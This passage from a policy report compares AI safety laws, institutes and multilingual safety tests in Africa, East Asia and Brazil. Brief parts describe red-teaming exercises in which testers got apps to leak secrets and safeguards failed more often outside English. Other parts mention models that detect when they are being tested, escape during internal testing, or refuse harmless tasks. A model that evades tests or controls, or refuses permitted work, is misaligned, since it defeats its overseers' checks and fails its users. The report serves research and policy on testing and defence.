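Suppose, for example, that the same virus starts with 10 cases in each of two cities and the number doubles every week. Doctors in one city notice after three weeks, when there are 80 cases, and stop the spread. The other city has few laboratories and hospital beds, and its doctors notice only after eight weeks, when there are 2,560 cases. If 2 percent of patients die with good hospital care and 6 percent die without it, the first city has one or two deaths and the second has about 150. In this invented example, a five-week delay and a shortage of beds multiply deaths nearly a hundredfold.

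Mistrust can make matters worse. Segun and colleagues note that during the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people who believed false stories refused treatment or even attacked health workers.

| Step in the argument | Support | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to start an outbreak | Warnings from scientists and developers | Conjecture; no publicly known case |
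| Late detection leads to many more cases | Arithmetic of exponential growth | Firm, though the delay varies |
| Rumours keep patients from treatment | Ebola in Congo | Documented, before today's chatbots |
| AI makes such rumours worse | Cheap text and audio in more languages | Plausible; nobody has measured the effect on deaths |
| Thin health systems raise the death toll | Follows from late detection and poor care | Likely, but not for every disease |

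Covid-19 gives reason for caution about the last step. Most African countries reported far lower death rates than Europe or the United States, partly because their populations are young, although some deaths went unregistered. Congolese doctors also know much more about Ebola than most European doctors do.

African countries are also more vulnerable to cyberattacks in some ways and less in others. Segun and colleagues expect AI coding tools to help attackers break into poorly protected government websites, and a ministry with few engineers would take longer to recover. But a clinic with paper records can keep treating patients when the network fails, and a country that mostly uses cash has less to lose from an attack on payments than one where people pay for everything by phone.

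In the outbreak example, the same release of the virus might stay below California's casualty threshold in Boston but easily exceed it in Goma, so a developer who considers only attacks on rich cities would underestimate the risk.

### How much power do these countries have?

A year earlier, Abungu had made a bolder claim with two other researchers. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help decide whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They assumed that highly capable AI might pursue goals of its own and cause such a catastrophe, and didn't try to convince readers who doubt it. They named four sources of influence:

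- computing sites, because a government can regulate supercomputers and data centres on its territory;
- human feedback, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers and often hire the raters in poorer countries;
- open models, because local developers could modify a published model and make it dangerous;
- international rules, which developing countries have helped to write before.

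A government can use this influence to make AI safer, or neglect it and become a weak link. Abungu and colleagues quote Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's warning that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology.

The claim about computing is the most developed. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and the fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Researchers cited in the paper estimated that 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough to host an AI supercomputer, which they took to mean having at least 10 megawatts of power. Abungu and his co-authors thought many sites in developing countries would qualify.

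The paper's African evidence is weak. It cites a 10-megawatt solar farm that supplies an Amazon data centre in South Africa, but the farm's output doesn't show how large the data centre is. The paper also acknowledges that OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa. Ten megawatts was a minimum for 2023, and the largest training sites have grown enormously since.

A bigger problem is that companies can go elsewhere. Abungu, Malonza and Adan expect developing countries to attract data centres because their governments are "a lot more desperate to attract investment". Governments that desperate are unlikely to impose strict safety conditions on investors. Kenya could also require the raters who provide human feedback to report dangerous model behaviour, but a developer might then hire raters in another country or replace some of them with software.

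Influence over international rules is more promising, because every state has a vote at the UN General Assembly and a company cannot take that vote away by moving abroad. Abungu and colleagues draw on two precedents. Developing countries argued in climate talks that cutting carbon would hold back their growth, and they argued in patent disputes that public health should come before intellectual property. Both arguments affected the rules. But such influence can also work against safety, because countries that come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development may resist any rule that slows it down. The New Delhi declaration looks a little like that outcome, although American pressure may explain its wording equally well.

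The two papers also fit together less neatly than they seem to, because the states with the best reasons to worry about advanced AI mostly lack the influence to do something about it. Singapore was one of the 2023 paper's main examples of a country with influence, but Abungu and colleagues excluded it from their definition of the Global South in 2024. The Democratic Republic of Congo has most of the vulnerabilities they describe and hardly any influence except its vote.

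### Dependence as the real emergency

Other African scholars think the emergency has already begun. Salami, whose 2024 article on "digital colonialism" Segun and colleagues cite, warns that AI credit scoring could shut people out of finance because it ignores how much of Africa's economy is informal. The software may classify a market trader who has repaid friends and savings clubs for twenty years as having no credit history. Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the African agenda, also wrote a book on AI and global inequality, *The New Empire of AI* (2024).

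On this view, the main danger is a lasting relationship in which Africans supply data, minerals and cheap labour, and foreign companies own the results. That labour includes content moderators in Nairobi, and AU officials list protection for platform workers as a likely gap in the law. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence. It starts from the unequal effects already visible in present systems and examines what happens to people who barely appear in the data and work outside the formal economy once governments automate science and economic policy.

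There is solid evidence that Africa depends on outside suppliers for AI. It has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres. Whether this amounts to colonialism depends partly on how the word is defined, since African governments invite much of the investment. But a country that can't run its own systems has little choice when a supplier raises prices, changes a model or leaves.

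Supporters of this view could say that a health ministry with three computer specialists should not assign one of them to work on the risk of human extinction. That is a fair point about priorities, but dependence on foreign technology can also make a disaster larger. If hospitals, banks and tax offices all rely on one foreign cloud service, a single attack or outage could stop them all. Owning more data centres would not prevent every disaster, because a laboratory accident abroad can still cause an epidemic in Lagos.

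The two camps overlap in practice. Abungu and Adan both signed the African agenda, which gives far more space to job losses and surveillance than to extinction. The camps disagree mostly about whether African officials should spend their time trying to influence frontier developers or protecting people at home. For most officials, protecting people at home is the better use of time because they have more power there. Disease surveillance, backup systems and moderators who speak local languages would be useful whichever danger comes first.

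### What African states can do now

Few African governments had done much specifically about AI safety by late 2023. The best available survey, the Global Index on Responsible AI, covered November 2021 to November 2023 and looked for laws, government action or work by outside groups on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. It found evidence of at least one of these in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed, and of all three only in Kenya.

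According to Segun and colleagues, 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, but enforcement is often weak. National AI strategies were rarer. When the African Union adopted its own in mid-2024, it counted six stand-alone national strategies, in Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Ten other countries had taken significant steps towards an AI policy or institution.

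| Country | Policy, as of 2024–25 | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Digital plan that calls for safe, well-understood AI | Only African member of the network of safety institutes |
| Rwanda | National AI policy, 2023 | Wants to be "Africa's AI lab"; centre for government use of AI |
| South Africa | Draft framework with a section on safety and security | Most organisations working on AI, about 30 percent of the African total |
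| Egypt | National strategy, 2021 | Start-ups and language technology |
| Morocco | Human rights council's report on AI | "Human rights by design"; research centre affiliated with UNESCO |
| Mauritius | Strategy from 2018 | Africa's highest score for AI readiness in 2023 |

Segun and colleagues observe that much of Africa's research and policy work on AI safety comes from outside government, from universities, civil society groups and Africans living abroad. Their group includes people from Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University and the Equiano Institute, as well as Oxford and Cambridge.

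African research groups lack the computing power to run large automated tests of frontier models. More processors would help, but the groups would also need access to the models, which a foreign government can easily cut off, as India's loss of access to Claude Mythos shows. An institute shared by several countries would probably cost less than 54 national institutes and be better placed to negotiate access.

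Kenya has the strongest international position. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it when the network met in the United States in November 2024. Membership lets Kenya hear what other countries' testers have found and raise African concerns with them. But as of August 2025 it was the only member without a dedicated safety institute, so it had no national team to repeat the tests or check the results in Kiswahili.

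## Safety laws and tests in Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Japan, South Korea and Singapore, the three Asian members of the network, have their own safety institutes, unlike Kenya. They can pay engineers to test AI models, and they have companies or research groups that build them. If governments with money and skills name the same catastrophes as California and the EU, the different priorities in India and much of Africa may have more to do with poverty and dependence on foreign suppliers than with being non-Western. The comparison is imperfect because all three countries also work closely with the United States on technology and defence.

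### South Korea's two kinds of risky AI

South Korea has the strictest law of the three. Its AI Basic Act and enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. The law sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, defined by what a system does, and "high-performance" AI, defined by how much computing was used to train it.

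High-impact systems are those that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives hiring and loan screening as examples, and the Act's list of fields also includes nuclear facilities, drinking water and eligibility for public services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

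South Korea's "high-impact" category covers much of what California's law leaves out. It would probably include software like Telangana's, which helped decide who got subsidised food, even if the software wrongly turned away only one family. The EU's "high-risk" category covers similar uses, so the idea isn't specifically Asian.

High-performance systems are those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations in total, the same order of magnitude as the thresholds in California and New York. The science ministry looked at the American threshold when it chose the number. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report on how they do so. As the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, one system can fall into both categories and carry both sets of duties.

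The Korean threshold determines which models the safety duties cover. The Act sets no harm threshold comparable to California's 50 deaths or billion dollars in damage, and it has no list of weapons. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, but leaves them to work out which risks are serious.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials described the duties for frontier models as a world first. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

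Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised not to fine companies for a while. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation and that the grace period ends on 22 January 2027. Such a fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, whereas California can impose up to $1 million.

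The ministry has other, more important powers. According to AlgeriaTech, it can already inspect companies, demand data, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a safety threat. A suspension could protect Korean users from a dangerous product, but not from a model that escapes abroad.

### Japan's law and the Hiroshima code

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japan's Cabinet Office says in its outline of the law that the country needs it because Japan is behind in developing and using AI and many citizens are worried about the technology. The prime minister chairs a new headquarters that includes every cabinet minister, and the government must write a national AI plan.

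Japan's AI Promotion Act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse. It has no category for frontier models and does not define catastrophe. A short guide titled *AI Promotion Act (Japan, 2025)* notes that the Act contains no bans or fines, only a power to ask companies to cooperate. Such a request may persuade a large Japanese company that deals with the same ministries regularly, but a developer in California has less reason to comply.

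Japan has done more about catastrophic AI harm internationally than domestically. It started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of rich democracies. That October, G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code also covers bias and threats to democratic values.

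The Hiroshima code also warns of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers finished later, uses almost the same words. Japan chaired the negotiations on the code, but the other six G7 countries are all Western, and any of them might have proposed the wording.

### Singapore's frameworks and the scientists' consensus

Singapore has no general AI law, though it has binding laws on narrower problems, such as deepfakes of candidates during elections. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital economy, publishes voluntary frameworks that advise companies on testing, incident reporting and human responsibility. These include one on generative AI, published in 2024, and one on AI agents, published in January 2026.

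Singapore's government has addressed the gravest harms mostly by bringing scientists together. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a Singaporean account of the first meeting, describes a consensus among more than 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which Casper, Mindermann and others (2026) warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". They also expect models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos to spread, some with safeguards that don't work.

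The scientists' third major concern is loss of control. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so staff may struggle to check whether the supervision works, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The scientists want tests that still work on such models, and secure access for outside evaluators.

This is close to the list in the European Code of Practice. Casper and Mindermann also cover other harms, such as sexual images made without the consent of the people shown, and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs. The 2026 edition adds a chapter on "societal resilience", which means preparing for attacks and failures that nobody managed to prevent. The chapter would probably appeal to African researchers who worry that the same disaster would kill more people in a country with few hospitals.

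The document is still weak evidence of what Singapore's government thinks. Its contributors took part as individuals, and the steering committee includes prominent scientists from North America and China. The contributors call it "not a policy document" and ask for agreed risk thresholds without proposing any. The government did pay for the meeting and help run it, which suggests that it takes these dangers seriously.

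The three countries' documents therefore differ from American law mainly in how they measure harm. None of them sets a number of deaths or requires a single incident. Where they do name catastrophes, they list the familiar causes of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Some of this agreement arose because South Korea followed an American threshold and Japan negotiated with the G7. But governments can choose which ideas to adopt, and India's committee left biological weapons off its list although India had seen many of the same texts.

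### Three institutes and an international network

Japan, Singapore and South Korea have AI safety institutes, none of which is a regulator. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a state agency for information technology. Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's is part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications.

Singapore, Japan and South Korea are three of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. MLex's *International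 Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

The work seems to have changed less than the name. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how outside evaluators can choose tests, compare results fairly and draw out everything a model can do. Singapore's institute also wrote about testing whole products rather than models alone, and France's institute wrote about what to test first when money and computing power are short. The French advice may be the most useful part for a country like Kenya.

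Six of the ten members are Western. None are from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia, Kenya is the only African member, and Singapore is the only one from Southeast Asia. India, which has something like a safety institute, is not a member, and neither is China. The members still tested models in Hindi and Telugu, because some of their staff speak those languages.

The network has run three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines how the work in these tests is divided, lists a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third. As of November 2026, the study had found no later exercise.

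Singapore led the language tests in both later exercises. It ran the models and wrote the guide for reviewers, while the other members translated questions and judged answers. Britain led the cybersecurity part of the agent test. Kenya supplied ten new tasks about fraud, so a country without a dedicated institute can still influence what the others test.

### What the language tests found

Singapore has also run two regional exercises of its own, in which people from many countries tried to make AI systems misbehave. The table compares all four exercises with a smaller study from 2026.

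| Test | Languages | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional exercise on bias, November 2024 | English and eight Asian languages | Four, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 | 54 experts from nine countries | 1,335 confirmed failures |
| Network test of chatbots, 2025 | Ten, from Cantonese to Telugu | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 15 and 26 percent of answers unacceptable |
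| Network test of agents, 2025 | Nine, from Farsi to Telugu | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks per language | 54 and 77 percent of tasks not passed |
| Regional exercise on data leaks, January 2026 | English and 12 Asian languages | SEA-LION and Gemma 3 | More than 80 testers from 14 countries | 22–48 percent of attacks worked in English, 26–59 percent in the others |
| Study of harmful requests, 2026 | English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 75 requests per language | No unsafe answers in English, 9.3 percent in the others |

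These percentages measure different things, so a higher number in one row does not mean a more dangerous model than in another.

In the first exercise, the testers behaved like ordinary users and looked for stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) found that 86 percent of the confirmed failures occurred after a single question. Some of the questions were innocent, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Gender bias was the most common category, at 26 percent of the failures. Each country chose its own main concerns, and India added caste, which a test written in the United States could easily omit.

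Regional languages accounted for 69 percent of the failures and English for 31 percent. These are shares of all the failures, so they do not show how often the models failed in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that the testers' command of each language affected the result. A follow-up online exercise with 308 people from seven countries confirmed another 1,887 failures.

The second exercise had a clearer measure, which was whether testers could get seven simulated apps to reveal a secret, first in English and then in their own languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four families. Two worked more often in regional languages than in English, with success rates of 59 percent against 48 and 53 percent against 22. The third worked about equally well in both. The fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, worked less often in regional languages, at 26 percent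 against 38. A technique that worked in Vietnamese failed to produce similar results in Malay, so a company can't assume that results in one Asian language hold for the others.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the network's test of chatbots, every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results, a smaller gap than one might expect. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The models were weakest at resisting users who try to talk them out of their rules. With at least one model, only about half the answers to such attempts were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Developers have plenty of Japanese text to train on, so a lack of data does not fully explain these results.

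Translation also caused problems. A Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers noticed that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested anything because his copyright had expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues also used a third AI model as a judge, which disagreed with human reviewers on 19 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

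Agents did much worse than chatbots. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The better model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 percent. Not every failure was dangerous, because the reviewers also failed agents that refused a harmless task or, in some cases, couldn't complete it for technical reasons. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only with one of the two models, and the ranking of the languages changed from one type of task to another. With 156 tasks per language, a gap of ten percentage points between two languages could be due to chance.

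South Korea and Singapore later tested AI agents together on 12 everyday tasks, such as customer service. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the web page hosting the scientists' report, also summarises this test. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled private data along the way, so a company that checks only whether tasks are completed would miss the problem.

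*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) offers the simplest comparison because it used the same requests in every language. It reports no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages, with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. The English result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, but the gap is probably real. Its size is less certain because one AI model translated the requests and another judged the answers, and if AI judges struggle with Japanese, they may well struggle with Yoruba too.

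### Do the tests say anything about catastrophe?

Together, the tests are decent evidence that safeguards against ordinary harms are less reliable outside English. The gap is often moderate, and safeguards occasionally work better in other languages than in English, but the gap appears in tests of bias, data leaks and crime. These results support the promise that companies made in New Delhi to test more languages.

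The tests are much weaker evidence about catastrophic harm. The network's chatbot exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's rules, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Llama study drew on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that includes some on chemical and biological weapons, but its totals mix these with many lesser harms. Britain's cybersecurity tests of agents come closest to the Western list, but the network was mostly trying to learn how to test agents rather than how dangerous they are.

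A model that answers a fraudster's requests in Kiswahili might also answer a terrorist's, but some developers have separate filters for weapons, which may work better or worse in Kiswahili than the ordinary safeguards do. An attacker also needs a useful answer, and Vij and colleagues found more invented facts and gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Those errors give some accidental protection, which will shrink as models become more fluent.

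All the models in these tests are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. *IndicSafe* (2026) is much larger, with 60,000 answers from ten models in 12 South Asian languages, but it covers nothing newer than models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. None of these results show how a model like Claude Mythos behaves in Burmese.

The Frontier Model Forum's case for testing weapons and cyber risks in more languages still holds, and it applies beyond the countries where people speak those languages. Anyone with translation software, including someone in Los Angeles, can exploit weak safeguards in Khmer. Fixing those safeguards would not require a new definition of catastrophe, because even California's definition covers expert help with a biological weapon in any language.

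### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Most Southeast Asian countries are outside the international network, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants its own. Malaysia promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired the association in 2025. The network is meant to help member states share expertise on AI safety, since few of them could afford a full institute.

So far the region's most visible testing has come from Singapore's government. All eleven ASEAN members except Timor-Leste, which had joined three months earlier, took part in the January 2026 exercise. Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar each had a partner institution that nominated testers, and ASEAN's working group on AI governance sent observers. The ASEAN network could build on this fairly cheaply by keeping the testers in contact and repeating the exercise when new models come out.

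It could also choose subjects that matter in the region, such as the scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, since the people who understand them live nearby. Enforcement would be harder because ASEAN works by consensus and cannot fine an AI company. Each government would have to act on the results under its own laws.

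## Brazil's AI bill and the BRICS statement

ASEAN leaves enforcement to its members' own laws, and Brazil's AI bill shows how hard a national law can be to pass. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill 2338/2023, and the lower house still hasn't voted on it. The bill starts from people's rights, unlike California's law, which starts from the size of a disaster. Layla Abdo, who heads the AI commission of the national bar association, told Correio Braziliense (2025) that the bill puts fundamental rights and democracy ahead of innovation. India's committee chose nearly the opposite priority, "innovation over restraint".

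Brazil also chaired the 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders' statement on AI from that summit puts more weight on state sovereignty.

### What the bill forbids

Article 13 of the Senate's text lists uses of AI that pose "excessive risk", which nobody may develop or use. A coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights groups reproduces the article in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). The bans cover:

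- systems meant to steer people's behaviour, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- systems meant to predict from people's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit crimes;
- systems meant to help create or spread child sexual abuse material;
- scoring by public authorities of people's social behaviour, if it limits access to services illegitimately or disproportionately;
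- autonomous weapons;
- live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces.

The ban on live facial recognition has wide exceptions. Police could still use it to investigate more serious crimes if a judge agrees. They could also use it to look for missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, or to find fugitives. The coalition argues that these exceptions legalise much of what police already do, and wants a complete ban on using live facial recognition for public security. It cites a case in which São Paulo's camera system misidentified an elderly man as a fugitive rapist. Many Brazilians would probably support using the technology to find missing children, but the exceptions go well beyond that.

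Several bans apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" causing the harm. The coalition objects that an image generator able to produce child abuse material would stay legal if its developer had designed it for something else. This objection is somewhat overstated, because the same article requires developers to take measures against forbidden uses of their systems. But the wording matters in practice. *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) cites 16 cases of sexual deepfakes made in Brazilian schools, with at least 72 victims. Everyone involved was under 18, and the pupils may well have used tools that companies offer for other purposes.

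### The same harms under California's law

The table compares what Article 13 forbids with what California's SB 53 could count as catastrophic.

| Use or harm | Forbidden by Brazil's Article 13? | Possibly catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that kills people | Yes | Only if a frontier model causes mass casualties without meaningful oversight; lawful federal use does not count |
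| Predicting who will commit crimes | Yes, if that is the purpose | No |
| Social scoring by the state | Yes, if illegitimate or disproportionate | No |
| Live facial recognition in public | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Creating child sexual abuse material | Yes, if that is the purpose | No |
| Manipulation that harms health or safety | Yes, if that is the purpose | Not a listed cause |
| Expert help with a biological weapon | Not named | Yes |
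| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Not named | Yes |
| Model that evades its developer's control | Not named | Yes |

The lists overlap only on machines that kill people without human supervision. Brazil's ban on these is weaker than it looks because the bill exempts systems used solely for national defence.

California's law requires plans and reports, whereas Article 13 of Brazil's bill would ban certain uses of AI even if they harmed only one person.

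Brazil's bill leaves out engineered epidemics, and it deserves some criticism for this if California's law does for leaving out social scoring. A Brazilian senator could answer, as California's defenders do, that other laws deal with the problem. Brazil's penal code already punishes anyone who causes an epidemic by spreading germs. But a criminal court acts after people have died, and it tries the person who released the germs, not the company whose model helped. The coalition says that bans can be added to the list but not removed, so the omission would at least be easy to repair.

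Brazil's list is not distinctively non-Western either, because the EU's AI Act also forbids social scoring, harmful manipulation, some kinds of crime prediction and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police. The criticism that Western rules ignore these harms applies to California's frontier law but not to the EU's Act.

### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The bill allows "high-risk" uses of AI but imposes heavier duties on them. The examples in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) include water and power supply, policing, health and education. A failure that cut off a city's water could easily become a catastrophe, but the category also covers a program that sorts job applications.

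Senators removed the AI in internet applications, including the algorithms that recommend posts, from an earlier draft's list of high-risk uses. Those algorithms matter a great deal for the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia. In *Complementação de Voto*, his report to the Senate's AI committee, Eduardo Gomes explains that he dropped the item because its wording was too generic and might threaten free expression. The coalition wants recommendation algorithms back on the list, together with credit scoring. Gomes kept risks to democracy and to the integrity of information among the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, so a regulator could restore the algorithms later.

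Gomes also made it optional for companies to check which category their systems fall into. Companies that do the check can gain benefits such as priority treatment from regulators. The coalition wants to make the check compulsory, which is reasonable because a company that skips it may not learn that the heavier duties apply to it.

Brazil's bill sets separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". DataGuidance, a legal information service, describes this as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on "individual and social fundamental rights". The definition includes no casualty figure and does not require the harm to affect a particular market. Neither the EU nor the Indian committee uses the term in this sense.

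An engineered epidemic would violate the right to life on a huge scale, so a model that helped cause one could plausibly fall under the definition. But developers may not look for that danger. According to Gomes, the bill calls for them to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, free expression, and the integrity of information and access to it. A company following that list would probably test for disinformation and discrimination long before it tested whether its model could help someone make a virus.

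The bill also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. The coalition welcomes this as protection for innovation. But the exemption leaves a serious gap on loss of control, because a model that escaped during a developer's internal tests would seem to fall outside the law.

Article 42, on reporting serious incidents, is the provision closest to the Californian idea of catastrophe. It covers risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment, as well as grave violations of fundamental rights and of the democratic process. Companies would report all of these incidents to the same authority. One senator wanted to delete the part on rights and democracy as too vague, but Gomes refused.

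### Two years in the lower house

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll call. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) calls the vote unanimous, but Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* names three senators who declared their opposition.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's opinion. Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* reports that in May 2026 he proposed taking the risk levels out of the bill and letting regulators decide which systems are high-risk. He argued that a new technology may be dangerous at first and much safer after testing. The change would make the law easier to update, but would move many of its hardest decisions from Congress to regulators. It is unclear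 whether the outright bans would survive.

The Chamber's president expected Ribeiro's report on 9 June. That day, he postponed the vote because the report was unfinished and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate (TNOnline, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). The Rio Times' automated newsroom checked the official record on 5 November and found no report and no date for a vote (*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). About 40 related bills were attached to the AI bill. Diniz and Garcia Redondo describe one rival, bill 762/2026, as focused on sectors where an error leads to the loss of lives, rights or essential services.

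If the deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if it were published on 1 January 2027, most of it would not apply until 31 December 2028.

The delay may still result in the bill covering a harm that the senators did not list. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, Ribeiro pointed out that leaders of large AI companies were themselves worried about "the risk of loss of control" (*o risco de perda de controle*), according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He also said that people cannot delegate their own responsibilities to machines. This is a rights-based reason to worry about loss of control, much like the African human rights commission's call for human control as a principle.

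### Could Brazil enforce it?

The bill would create a national system for AI regulation, known by its Portuguese initials SIA. Vilela, a columnist in Brasília, identifies the data protection authority, ANPD, as its coordinator. Agencies for health, energy, telecoms and other sectors would keep their own powers, and the coordinator would regulate activities that no agency covers. The coordinator would therefore be responsible for a general-purpose chatbot before a bank or hospital adopted it, whereas India's guidelines leave that responsibility unassigned.

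The government has proposed the SIA in a separate bill, probably because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws on the duties of executive bodies. Congress therefore has to pass both bills for the system to work.

Brazil has more leverage over foreign companies than most countries in the Global South because a developer that left would lose a large market. Around 50 million Brazilians use generative AI, and OpenAI's figures, cited by Diniz and Garcia Redondo, rank Brazil third in ChatGPT use, behind the United States and India. The Senate's version of the bill allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, roughly nine times California's maximum.

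Brazilian authorities have already acted against large foreign platforms under existing law. In July 2024 the data protection authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. That August, a Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X nationwide, and he restored it in October after the company paid its fines and obeyed his orders. The block showed that Brazil can make a foreign company comply, though critics called it censorship.

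Those cases involved products that Brazilians were using. A court can block a website much more easily than it can find out whether a model in California has learned to attack power grids. Brazil is also outside the international network of safety institutes. The Rio Times notes that it is not settled whether the bill would apply to American developers.

Brazil also faces trade pressure from the United States, which *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) describes as growing while deputies considered a competition bill for large digital platforms. Two days after that article, the deputies passed the bill despite the pressure and sent it to the Senate (*Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, The Rio Times, 2026). This suggests that American pressure alone does not explain why the AI bill is stuck. The AI bill has far more opponents at home because it affects banks, hospitals,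 police forces and publishers as well as five American companies.

### The BRICS statement

Brazil hosted the BRICS leaders in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article from Chinese state media, describes the AI statement as the first text on AI governance the group's leaders had agreed on.

Before the BRICS statement, attention focused on economic and personal harms. Reuters' *BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use* (2025) describes a draft calling for protection against excessive data collection and for ways to pay fairly for material used in AI. The copyright articles in Brazil's bill would similarly require developers to disclose and pay for the protected works they use. As chair, Brazil may have supplied the idea, but other members with large film or music industries had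 the same interest.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, put the concern more bluntly at the summit, saying that AI must not be "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". D'Auria quotes him in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, on the Brazilian chair's website.

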